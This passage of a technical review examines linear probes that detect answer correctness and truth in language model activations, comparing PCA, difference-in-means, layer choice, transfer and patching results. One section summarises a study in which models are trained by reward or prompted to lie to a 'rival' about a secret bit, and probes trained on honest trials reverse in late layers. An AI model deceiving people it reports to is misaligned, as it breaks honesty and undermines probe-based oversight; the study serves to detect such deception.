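where $t$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $s$ is +1 for ordinary statements and −1 for those with "not". The product $ts$ is +1 whenever the two names belong together. The difference in means is then $2(a+b)$ for ordinary statements and $2(a-b)$ for negated ones. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, the cosine between these two differences is

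$$\frac{\|a\|^2-\|b\|^2}{\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2}.$$

The cosine is −0.6 when association is twice as strong as truth, 0 when the two are equally strong, and 0.6 when truth is twice as strong. At −0.6, a probe trained on ordinary statements misclassifies most negated ones.

The 13-billion-parameter model seems to pass through all three cases. Marks and Tegmark found that in early layers, true and false statements about cities separated in one direction and their negated versions in the opposite direction. The two directions were perpendicular around layer 12 and similar in later layers. Statements with "larger than" and "smaller than" separated in opposite directions in this model but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter one.

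If a researcher pools ordinary and negated statements and association is stronger than truth, the first principal component is $b$. It separates true from false within each half of the data, but its AUROC over the whole set is 0.5. Averaging the two differences in means cancels $b$ and gives $2a$. This may be why probes trained on statements together with their opposites generalised better.

### One direction among thousands

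Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much of the signal lies along the difference in means. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with answers from TruthfulQA and replies from two dialogue datasets. The datasets supplied both the factual and the hallucinated answers, so the target was whether an offered answer is right. These are average AUROCs over the nine combinations:

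| What the classifier received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means only | 0.834 |
| Difference in means and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Everything, without a penalty on large weights | 0.928 |
| Everything, with a penalty | 0.952 |
| Everything except the difference in means | 0.499 |

Removing the difference in means, as in the last row, makes the two class averages identical. This leaves a linear probe with almost nothing to learn, however many dimensions the signal had, so the result doesn't prove that the signal has only one. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about their own removal experiments in *The Confidence Manifold*.

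The other directions can still help. In the earlier example where right options also average higher on the topic axis, the difference in means alone had an AUROC of 0.61. The one direction left after removing it has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but the two together reach 0.998 because the classifier can use the second to subtract the topic from the first. Something similar probably explains the rise from 0.834 to 0.952. A discriminant classifier with a cautious estimate of the within-class scatter reached 0.920, which closes about 73% of that gap.

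The difference-in-means direction accounts for less than 3% of the total variance. At 3%, up to 32 other perpendicular directions could each account for at least as much. The class averages lie 1.2 to 1.6 within-class standard deviations apart along the direction. With balanced classes, a distance of $d$ standard deviations adds $d^2/4$ to a within-class variance of 1, so correctness accounts for 26% to 39% of the variance along the direction, or at most about 1.2% of the total.

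A signal can need very few dimensions and still not appear in a PCA plot, because the number of dimensions a difference occupies is separate from the variance it produces. Lee and colleagues also compared supervised directions with those from a singular value decomposition. In one comparison, the supervised directions scored 0.926 and the unsupervised ones 0.795, but in another the scores were 0.941 and 0.929. The gap probably depends on how many unsupervised directions the classifier receives, since enough of them would preserve the class difference.

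A signal along one direction can involve many coordinates. A probe limited to 200 selected coordinates out of roughly 4,000 kept 98.3% of the full probe's AUROC, and 100 random coordinates gave an AUROC of 0.840. When the 20 best coordinates were selected on different parts of the data, only four were the same each time.

The scores may be slightly too high. Lee and colleagues balanced their training and test sets by label but don't say whether they kept each question's answers in the same set, and their TruthfulQA data has about five answers per question. The inflation is probably small, because Cho and colleagues did keep each question's answers together and got 0.92 on TruthfulQA for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, compared with 0.937 and 0.940 here.

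### What a count of dimensions means

Cho and colleagues tested 11 models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5-14B. They gave each model TruthfulQA questions with a right or a wrong answer and reduced the activations with partial least squares (PLS). This method uses labels. Its first direction has the greatest covariance with them, which for two classes means the difference in means, and each later direction does the same with what remains. They then trained a probe on the first few directions:

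| Model | 1 dimension | 3 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 | 0.720 | 0.621 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.814 | 0.858 | 0.873 | 0.810 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.849 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.939 |

In *The Confidence Manifold*, every model did best with 2 to 8 dimensions. An earlier version, which covered nine models, gave a range of 3 to 8.

A linear probe combines all the PLS directions it receives into a single direction, so these numbers don't mean that correctness has several separate parts. In the example with topic and correctness, the count would be two, even though the best classifier depends almost entirely on the correctness axis. The sweep therefore partly measures how much scatter the probe has to correct for.

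Cho and colleagues interpret the decline after the peak as evidence that the signal occupies few dimensions, but the decline also depends on the amount of training data. PLS uses the labels to choose every direction, so the later ones increasingly fit chance patterns in the training set. With larger datasets and a strong penalty on large weights, Lee and colleagues found that two PLS directions scored 0.910, which was 0.044 below their full-dimensional method. These results suggest that a few well-chosen directions give most of the performance, and that the rest can help if there are enough labels.

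Cho and colleagues' claim of at most five causal dimensions applies to a trained classifier, and the language model itself could use more. They swapped part of the saved activation between right and wrong answers and looked for the smallest part that reversed the classifier's prediction. In a separate experiment on Qwen2-7B, they changed the language model's own behaviour. Pushing its activations along the probe's direction moved the error rate from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, while random directions had almost no effect. This experiment tested only one direction, so it doesn't show how many the model uses.

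Scaling the activations matters for labelled methods too. On GPT-2, the difference in means had an AUROC of 0.47 on the raw activations and 0.72 after the researchers rescaled every coordinate to the same spread. A few coordinates with very large values had presumably dominated the difference, as they can in PCA.

### How many labels?

A difference in means needs few labels because it only requires two averages. On Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues reduced the activations to eight PLS directions and classified each answer by which class average was closer:

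| Labelled examples | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.638 |
| 25 | 0.780 |
| 50 | 0.827 |
| 100 | 0.869 |
| 400 | 0.907 |

Logistic regression and the class averages performed within half a point of each other with up to 100 labels. The class averages did slightly better with 200 or more.

On GPT-2, 25 labels gave an AUROC of 0.69, which Cho and colleagues describe as 90% of the full-data value (89% in the earlier version). That percentage overstates the result because guessing already scores 0.5. On both GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B, 25 labels give about 70% of the full-data improvement over guessing.

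Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predicted something different, whether the model's upcoming answer would be right, but they also needed little data. Their difference-in-means method worked well with 160 trivia questions, and with 2,560 it matched the result from all 48,540.

Such counts usually leave out the labels needed to choose a layer, and the choice of layer can matter more than the number of dimensions. In one model, Cho and colleagues found that the AUROC with five dimensions ranged from 0.52 at the input to 0.92 at layer 23, where one dimension alone gave 0.86. A researcher with 25 labels can estimate a direction at a known layer, but would have trouble finding the layer.

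### Plots, ratios and probes can pick different layers

Choosing the layer with a measure that requires no classifier might take less computation. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, compared such a measure with probes and PCA plots on the same activations. The three models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 7 or 8 billion parameters, stored at 4-bit precision to save memory. Each of the four datasets had 400 items, and the target was whether a supplied answer or claim was right.

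Aiersilan's separation ratio is the distance between the two class averages divided by the average spread within the classes. Computing it takes labels but no training. On TruthfulQA, the ratio was highest at or near the layer where linear probes did best for two models. In Llama, the ratio was highest at layer 14, and the best probe was at layer 13, with an AUROC of 0.914. In Qwen, both were highest at layer 19, where the probe's AUROC was 0.915. PCA plots from Llama's layer 14 and Qwen's layer 19 also showed right and wrong answers clearly separated.

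The main text reports that the ratio levels off where probes do best. But in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, the ratio was highest at layer 0, before any attention or MLP:

| Model and dataset | Highest ratio | Best linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, FEVER | Layer 0 | Layer 17 |
| Mistral, TruthfulQA | Layer 0 | Layer 16 |
| Mistral, HaluEval | Layer 0 | Layer 18 |
| Mistral, FEVER | Layer 0 | Layer 14 |
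| Qwen, HaluEval | Layer 0 | Layer 19 |
| Qwen, FEVER | Layer 0 | Layer 20 |

At layer 0, the activation at the last token depends only on which token it is. The model hasn't yet combined the answer with the question, so it can't have computed whether the answer is right. PCA plots from this layer showed heavily overlapping clouds. Aiersilan attributes the high ratios to differences in wording.

The ratio fails for much the same reason as PCA. It divides by the spread in all directions, including those that a probe can ignore. In the original two-dimensional example, where right and wrong options have the same topics, the averages are 2 units apart and the total within-class spread is about 10, so the ratio is 0.2 even though a probe scores 0.998. A layer with only one coordinate, averages 0.3 apart and a standard deviation of 1 would have a higher ratio, 0.3, but a best AUROC of only 0.58,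 so choosing by ratio would select the worse layer.

The exact layers in the table are uncertain because each test set contained only 80 items. A difference between layers 14 and 17 could easily be noise, but one between layers 0 and 14 is much less likely to be.

### PCA on passing and failing programs

Some methods that use PCA are supervised. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) compared a linear probe with one such method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote ten programs for each problem. Both methods predicted whether a program passes its tests.

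For each training problem with both a passing and a failing program, LAT subtracts one program's activation from the other's, then takes the first principal component of these differences. It uses labels to form the pairs and to choose the component's sign. CRC-TPC also pairs opposites, but doesn't need to know which member is right. Subtracting the average difference before PCA can remove the signal if every difference goes from fail to pass, as subtracting an average can for CCS on unbalanced data.

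The researchers trained both methods in one setting and tested them in the same setting or a different one. LiveCodeBench contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries.

| Model | Test | Probe | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Same programming language | 0.878 | 0.807 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Different language | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Qwen3-Coder | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.656 | 0.580 |
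| Qwen3-Coder | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.697 | 0.731 |
| gpt-oss | Same programming language | 0.859 | 0.760 |
| gpt-oss | Different language | 0.693 | 0.666 |
| gpt-oss | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.575 | 0.618 |
| gpt-oss | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.690 | 0.676 |

The probe was clearly better when the programming language stayed the same. When something changed, each method did better in three of the six comparisons. LAT's performance dropped less than the probe's when the language changed, perhaps because subtracting the activations of two programs for the same problem removes much of what is specific to the problem and the language.

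Much of both methods' score comes from distinguishing hard problems from easy ones. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same problem, in a new language, every method had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.64. This included LAT, even though each of its training pairs came from a single problem.

They also tested whether a probe generalises better simply because it uses fewer dimensions. The probes predicted whether the model's own yes-or-no verdict on a program is right. Using activation patching, they found six dimensions in Qwen3-Coder that control this verdict. In new languages, a probe on those dimensions averaged 0.728, compared with 0.668 for a probe on the whole activation. Probes on random sets of six dimensions scored only 0.48 to 0.61, so the choice of dimensions mattered, not just their number. The six-dimension probe's advantage over the best other method disappeared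 when the target was whether the program passes its tests.

### How far does one direction transfer?

A direction that works well on one dataset may fail on another. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on science questions, commonsense questions and claims from FEVER, which can be checked against Wikipedia. The average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Probes trained directly on the new datasets did much better, scoring 0.89 to 0.95 for Qwen2-7B, so the signal was still there.

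Training on several other datasets at once raised transfer scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five larger models, which were all instruction-tuned. The three GPT-2 models gained at most 5.2 points. Using fewer dimensions also helped. On Qwen2-7B, a probe with five PLS dimensions scored 0.64 on the science questions, while a probe on all 3,584 dimensions scored 0.50.

Probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, so they tended to rank hallucinated answers above correct ones. Probes trained on HaluEval itself were almost perfect, even on GPT-2, where the AUROC was 0.977. On commonsense questions, GPT-2's probe reached only 0.546. It seems unlikely that such a weak model detects nearly every hallucination, so a simpler difference, such as the style of the answers, probably separates the two classes in HaluEval.

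Transfer was much better among Marks and Tegmark's simple statements. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) also reports a single transferable direction for text that the given context doesn't support, in Google's Gemma-2 models. In both cases the label has the same meaning throughout, which is less clear when a probe trained on common misconceptions is tested on dialogue replies.

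A direction that predicts whether a coming answer will be right transfers to some kinds of question but not others. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained one on trivia and compared it with baselines that included the model's stated confidence and classifiers that used only the question's text. The direction beat the best baseline by 5 to 18 points on which country a city is in, 10 to 22 on people's birth years and 4 to 15 on Olympic medals. On GSM8K it scored near chance even when trained on more trivia questions, probably because GSM8K needs a different direction rather than because the trivia direction was estimated noisily.

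Their description of this as a failure to transfer to arithmetic is too broad, because the trivia direction beat the best baseline by 28 to 39 points on simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?". The difficulty seems to be with word problems that take several steps. Before the model starts such a problem, its activations may contain little information about whether it will make a mistake.

A signal of this kind also exists in newer models. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, used activations from before the answer to separate obscure facts that a model usually gets right from those it never got right in eight attempts. Leaving out the facts that a model only sometimes gets right makes this task easier. The AUROC was 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B. It was lower for the larger models, but three models from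 two families are too few to establish a trend, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the signal strongest in their largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

A direction can fail when the answers come from a different source, even with the same model and the same kind of question. On commonsense questions, Cho and colleagues found that their classifier for Qwen2-7B scored 0.957 on answers supplied by the dataset, but only 0.688 on answers the model chose itself. The model often would not have chosen the wrong answers in the dataset. When it does choose a wrong answer, it has usually rated that answer above the right one, so a direction that partly tracks the model's preference will miss many of its mistakes.

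## Do late layers turn correctness into a decision?

A probe may track the right answer at some layers and the model's preferred answer at others. Wong and colleagues suggest that late layers reorganise correctness into a more "decision-like" representation. They don't define the term, but it presumably means that activations are organised by the answer the model is about to give, rather than by whether each option is right. This would explain why right and wrong options separated most clearly in their PCA plots of the middle layers, while their probes did well through to the final layer. They offer this only as a plausible interpretation and did not test it directly.

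### The plots and the probes

Wong and colleagues used 100 questions about colours in addition to the ARC-Easy science questions. Each colour question includes the answer ("This object is white. What color is this object?") and then lists four colours, so the model only has to copy the answer.

Wong and colleagues first plotted the activations at the option letters in the colour questions. These grouped by the option's position in the list, and the first component separated the first option from the rest. Within each later group, the points split by whether a preceding option was right, most clearly in the middle layers. Activations at the colour words and the following line breaks also separated by whether the current option was right. Wong and colleagues point out that this last separation might only reflect whether the colour had already appeared in the question, so they also plotted activations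 for 200 ARC-Easy questions. There they saw only "some degree of separability", for example at layer 12 of Llama and layer 20 of Qwen.

The probes, trained on ARC-Easy at the line break after each option, improved through the middle layers and stayed strong in the last ones. Without retraining, their directions ranked the colour options perfectly in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 20 to 35 of Qwen.

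The suggestion that late layers turn correctness into a decision comes from comparing these plots with these probes, which differ in more than method. The clearest plots use colour questions, while the probes use science questions. The ARC-Easy plots use activations at the letters, before the model has read the option that follows. At the letter C, a plot can therefore show at most whether A or B was right, while the probe at the next line break predicts whether C is right. Wong and colleagues also judged the plots by eye, on two components, and don't make clear whether the probe's label is the right option or the model's choice. A fairer comparison would run both methods on the same activations and score both with AUROC.

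### From an option to a letter

A second set of probes predicted which of the four options wins, using tokens after the whole list. At the line break after option D, the winner became decodable in the middle layers. At the tokens of "Answer: (", the winner was hard to decode until the late layers, where accuracy rose sharply.

In an ordinary prompt the second option is always B, so these probes could be tracking either the position or the letter. To find out which, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters, kept the options in the same order, and tested the probes without retraining them. If the second option is correct and now has the letter D, a probe that tracks position still predicts the second option, while one that tracks the letter predicts D. At the line break, the middle-layer probes predicted the position well, but no layer's probes predicted the new letter. Near the open bracket,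 the late-layer probes predicted the letter but not the position. The model therefore seems to select an option first and map it to its letter later.

This is good evidence for a decision-like representation in late layers, but only at the open bracket. The probes for individual options use activations at the line breaks, which can influence the answer only through attention in later layers. A line break's activation in the last layer therefore can't contribute to the answer. The model uses it only to predict the next token, which for the first three options is another open bracket. The correctness signal there may be left over from earlier layers.

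In late layers, the winner became harder to decode at the line break after option D. Wong and colleagues suggest that this information is no longer necessary at the line break once attention has copied it to the answer tokens.

### Changing the signal

Wong and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the model uses these directions. They took a clean prompt and a changed version in which the right option had swapped either its letter or its content with another option. For a probe direction $w$ of length 1, they replaced only the coordinate along $w$:

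$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{changed}} + \left(w^\top h_{\text{clean}} - w^\top h_{\text{changed}}\right) w.$$

They then measured the logit of the clean prompt's answer, which is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The result is a faithfulness score:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{changed}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{changed}}}.$$

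A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean logit. The options had moved between the two prompts, so Wong and colleagues could match them either by letter or by content. They also repeated the test with the whole activation.

| Model and change | Probe direction, by letter | Probe direction, by content | Whole activation, by letter | Whole activation, by content |
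|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letter moved | 0.87 | −0.01 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Llama, content moved | 0.75 | −0.28 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Qwen, letter moved | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Qwen, content moved | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

A probe direction that carried only correctness, and nothing about letters, would give nearly the same results, though Wong and colleagues conclude that the direction is tied to the letter. Suppose the correct answer is white, which is option A in the clean prompt. In the changed prompt, white is option B and grey is option A. Pairing by content copies white's high score onto white, which already has a high score, so nothing changes. Pairing by letter copies A's high score onto grey and B's low score onto white. Grey now has the high score, so the model answers A. The only result this leaves unexplained is the −0.28 from pairing by content, which should have had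 no effect.

The results paired by letter still show that changing one direction at the line breaks changed the answer, strongly in Llama and about half as much in Qwen, so the models must use something that lies along that direction. But the table doesn't break the results down by layer, so it doesn't show whether the late layers use it.

The whole activation contains information besides correctness. When the letter had moved, copying the whole activation from clean white to changed white completely restored Llama's answer, presumably because the activation also contained the old letter. When the content had moved, pairing by content worked much better than pairing by letter in Llama but worse in Qwen, so the two models seem to store the options differently.

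Patching the winner probe's directions had almost no effect at the line break after option D or at the word "Answer". The effect rose sharply at the open bracket, where faithfulness went above 1. The winner can therefore be decoded well before the model's answer depends on it in the form the probe reads. The model may be relying on the evaluations stored after each option rather than on a summary after the last one. Wong and colleagues caution against reading too much into such differences, because one test changed a single direction and the other changed several.

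### Has the direction changed?

Three things could explain why the plots and the probes give different results in late layers. The correctness signal may lie along a new direction, other variation in the activations may have grown, or the late probes may be detecting the model's choice. More than one of these could be true.

Researchers run PCA separately at each layer, so it would find a new direction for correctness as easily as the old one if the difference between right and wrong options were still large compared with other variation in the activations. For the decision-like account to explain the plots, the difference must also have become relatively smaller or spread over several components.

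A researcher can test whether the direction changes between layers by training a probe at one layer and applying it at another. If a probe trained at layer 14 keeps its AUROC at layer 27, its direction still works there. If its AUROC falls but a new probe trained at layer 27 does well, the direction has changed.

Many studies instead compare the probes' weight vectors by their cosine, which can be misleading. In the two-dimensional example, topic had a variance of 100 and correctness a variance of 1.25. Take two probes with weights $(0.1, 1)$ and $(-0.1, 1)$. Their cosine is 0.98, but the correlation between their scores is

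$$\frac{-0.01 \times 100 + 1.25}{0.01 \times 100 + 1.25} = \frac{0.25}{2.25} \approx 0.11,$$

because the small weights on topic have opposite signs and topic varies so much. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites a correlation of only 0.59 between the plain cosine of two truth probes and how well one works on the other's task. Weighting the cosine by the covariance of the activations predicted the transfer almost perfectly.

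The available comparisons suggest that the largest changes happen before the late layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes for the truth of statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. For simple facts about cities, the probe directions differed among early layers but were much more alike among late layers. The late directions converged less for arithmetic and counting.

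In the same study, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7, and a general truth direction for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction accounted for more. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on plain statements classified those statements almost perfectly but got nearly all negated ones wrong. Probes at two layers can therefore both be highly accurate while relying on quite different signals.

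Cho and colleagues use probes to predict whether an offered answer is right. They also found that probe weights are similar within blocks of neighbouring layers, with an average similarity of 0.81, but not between blocks.

The best example of a full transfer test between layers comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), which looks for a model's preferences rather than correctness. Its probes fell into an early block (layers 2 to 17) and a late block (layers 29 to 59), and the directions in one block were nearly perpendicular to those in the other. A probe trained at any layer from 26 onwards worked well at any other layer in that range, but probes transferred poorly between the two halves of the network.

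If correctness at Wong and colleagues' line breaks behaves the same way, its direction should be fairly stable over the late layers, where the separation disappeared from their plots. But none of these studies used activations at the line breaks of multiple-choice questions. Running the test there would take little compute.

### Has other variation grown?

As the two-dimensional example showed, an unchanged correctness signal can disappear from a PCA plot when topic variance grows. Even a signal that has become stronger can disappear if other variation has grown faster.

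To test this, a researcher can compare the variance due to the class difference, $\tfrac{3}{16}\|\delta\|^2$ for four-option questions, with the variance of the top components at every layer, using the same activations. If other variation is responsible, the separation should reappear in some later component, and subtracting each question's average from its four options should move it to an earlier one. If the class difference itself has shrunk, $\tfrac{3}{16}\|\delta\|^2$ will be smaller.

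Wong and colleagues don't report these variances, but other measurements show that the background can change a lot with depth. Cho and colleagues estimate that activations occupy 20 to 55 dimensions in early layers and only 8 to 12 at the layer where their probes do best. In the small Pythia model described earlier, the first component's share of the variance rose again at the last layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the ratio of variance between the true and false classes to variance within them peaked at different layers for different tasks. The separation in a plot could therefore fade at one depth for colour questions and at another for science questions, without any general change in how the model represents correctness.

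This explanation is the simplest of the three because it requires no change in the signal. It also has an obvious cause at the line breaks, where the last layers have to prepare the next token, but the measurement is still needed to test it.

### Right option or chosen option?

A probe trained on questions the model mostly answers correctly could track correctness in the middle layers and the model's choice in the late ones without a visible drop in accuracy. Researchers can check this by testing the probe only on questions the model gets wrong, to see whether it gives its highest score to the right option, the chosen one or one of the other two. If a model answers 90% of ARC-Easy correctly, it gets about 237 of the full 2,365 questions wrong, but only about 24 of those are in the tenth that Wong and colleagues held out. Rotating which tenth is held out would make all 237 available.

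When a model wrongly judges that option C is right and therefore chooses C, its evaluation and its choice coincide, so natural mistakes like this can't separate the two. Separating them requires cases where the model has the right answer but gives another one.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, in the prompt. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. A code that changes on every trial determines which letter stands for which bit. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the model should give are the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could track either. On rival trials, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to exactly 1.

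Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reward until it answered falsely on every rival trial that was tested. These are the final-layer AUROCs for the true bit on rival trials, for this model and several others:

| Model | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained by reward | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to deceive | 0.019 | 1.000 |
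| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward, same answer to every rival | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained by reward, same answer to every rival | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The ally-trained probe ranked the true bit perfectly in earlier layers of the deceptive models, but its ranking reversed in later ones. Wong and colleagues' accuracy curves could hide this switch. The two models that gave every rival the same answer show that the reversal isn't automatic.

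The last column shows that the true bit was still present. In the reward-trained Gemma model, a probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there. This probe had about twice as many training examples, which may explain some of its advantage. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have found only a copy of it.

When the model had to compare two quantities to work out the bit, the probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. At layer 40, the ally-trained probe still fell below chance, to 0.374 in Gemma and 0.285 in Qwen, but these models lied much less consistently. The late switch therefore seems real for answers the model has been trained or told to get wrong, but it is less clear whether it also happens with ordinary mistakes.

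When a new probe is trained at each layer, a change in score could mean that the activations changed or only that the probe did. Jayabahu shows this with 14 versions of an instruction, all at the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. On rival trials, new probes for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, both kinds of probe were perfectly accurate on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. A fixed probe can also do worse than a new one. When Jayabahu applied a probe trained on the stated bit to the inferred bit, it scored 0.282, while a new probe reached 1.000. A study of depth should therefore report results from both fixed and new probes.

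For ordinary errors, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a final-layer probe only on trials where the model had chosen the wrong one of about 50 candidates. The probe recovered the right candidate 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate of guessing. So the right answer can still be decoded from the final layer when the model gives a wrong one, as Sun and colleagues also found for sums. But a probe trained only on mistakes learns to separate the right answer from the chosen one, so this result doesn't show which of the two a probe trained mostly on trials the model got right would predict.

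*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) sorts mistakes more finely, by whether a probe picks the right one of six candidates and whether the model's own output gives that candidate at least one sixth of the probability. Among the mistakes on which the probe was right, those where the output gave the right candidate less than one sixth rose from 64 to 147 during the training of Pythia-1.4B, and those where it gave at least one sixth rose from 11 to 78. So near the end of training, about two thirds of the mistakes that the probe got right were not near misses in the output. The researchers chose the probe's layer separately at each stage, so the counts don't describe one fixed layer.

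### Where other probes do best

Several studies find that the correctness signal weakens in late layers. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) gave models 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport rules. Each question was followed once by a correct one-token answer and once by a wrong one, and Marín trained probes on the activation at that token. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) trained several kinds of probe on true and false statements. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studied Qwen3-1.7B and also tried to separate refusals from wrong answers.

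| Study | Target | Where the probe does best |
|---|---|---|
| Marín | Rightness of an offered answer | 21% to 52% of depth, then accuracy falls by 0.07 to 0.12 |
| Cho and colleagues | Rightness of an offered answer | 46% to 75% of depth in larger models, last layer in GPT-2 models |
| *How Context Shapes Truth* | Truth of a statement | Middle layers |
| *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* | Truth of a simple fact | Nearly perfect from layer 4 of 32 |
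| *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* | Truth of a sum or other calculation | Much later than for facts |
| *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* | Whether the model's answer is right | Middle layers |
| *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* | Refusal or wrong answer | Last layer |

The last two rows fit the idea that late layers are organised more by what the model is about to do, but they come from one model and one dataset. At the last layer, the probe separated refusals from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.944. Features of the prompt alone could account for part of the correctness result.

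Marín reports the clearest decline, including in Llama 3.2 3B, whose base version is closely related to the model that Wong and colleagues used. Accuracy for Llama 3.2 3B peaked at 0.78. There are two reasons for caution. Marín also reports nearly perfect AUROCs within each of the three subjects from the early middle layers onwards, which is hard to reconcile with a peak accuracy of 0.74 to 0.85. And the paper doesn't mention keeping the right and wrong versions of a question in the same fold during cross-validation. If the two versions were in different folds, a probe that recognised the question would tend to give the held-out version the wrong label, perhaps more in some layers than in others.

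Marín found no layer in LLaMA-2 13B or Mistral 7B at which copying the activation from the right version into the wrong one consistently restored the right answer. This is puzzling because the two versions differ only in their last token, so replacing the whole activation at that token, at any layer, should make all later computation identical to the right version's. A fault in the patching seems more likely than a decision spread over many layers, so the result should probably carry little weight.

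The choice of token may explain some of the disagreement between profiles. Late layers have to produce the answer at the token where the model is about to answer, but at a token inside or after an offered answer they have to predict whatever text comes next, and the answer's correctness may hardly matter for that. Wong and colleagues' winner probes fit this explanation, since they became more accurate in late layers near the open bracket and less accurate at the line break after option D. The probes for individual options fit it less well because they stayed accurate through the last layers.

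### What reaches the output

The model's output depends on a much narrower part of the last activation than a probe does. Each possible next token $v$ has a learned vector $w_v$, and its logit is the product $h^\top w_v$. For a choice between a right answer and a wrong one, only

$$h^\top (w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{wrong}})$$

matters. A probe can use any direction. If right and wrong cases differ only along a direction perpendicular to $w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{wrong}}$, a probe can be perfect while the output is no better than a guess.

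He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, observed such a gap during training. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", not "is". At training step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a probe on the last activation could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, but the model's output was at chance. The researchers also applied output vectors from other intermediate stages of training to the same activations, and none did better than chance. In much smaller models, raising only the learning rate of the output vectors closed a similar gap sooner.

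The gap mostly closed later in training, so slow learning of the output vectors can't by itself explain the mistakes of finished models. But probes and outputs still differ in finished models. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) describes cases where a linear probe decodes the right label even though the model's scores for the candidate answers favour a wrong one. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) finds that increasing support for the right answer inside the model corrects the first token of most failures in most models. Most of the full answers remained wrong, which suggests that the missing step is sometimes more than a choice between two tokens.

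Counting tasks show where such answers can go wrong. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), a linear probe recovered the number of times a token had appeared. In Llama-3.2-3B, the probe explained more than 99% of the variance in the count through the early and middle layers and 93% at the last layer. Researchers often track a model's answer through the layers with the logit lens, which applies the output vectors to earlier activations. In the models that miscounted, the wrong answer became fixed only at 85% to 93% of the depth. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it first appeared at layer 22 and became stable at layer 24.

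*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports something similar for counting the letters in a word. Probes could find the count, but the last layers lowered the right answer's probability. The last MLP alone removed about 7.5% of that probability. In these tasks the late layers seem to override a correct count with a simpler guess, although both papers concern a narrow kind of question that small models are known to struggle with.

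*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) also found that the answer appears late in calculations with plus and minus signs. In all five models, the sign the model would write became clearly visible only in the last quarter of the layers, whether it was right or wrong. In one model, the written sign's typical lead at the end was 26.0 for right answers and 7.1 for wrong ones. In Phi-4-14B the order was reversed, with a peak of 22.1 for wrong answers and 16.0 at the end for right ones, so a large late lead does not reliably indicate a correct answer.

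Even so, the late layers don't discard everything except the answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed pictures of simple objects to models that take images as well as text. They asked whether a certain object was present and requested a one-word reply, then tried to decode the object's properties from different parts of the computation. These are the balanced accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B:

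| What the probe received | Colour | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
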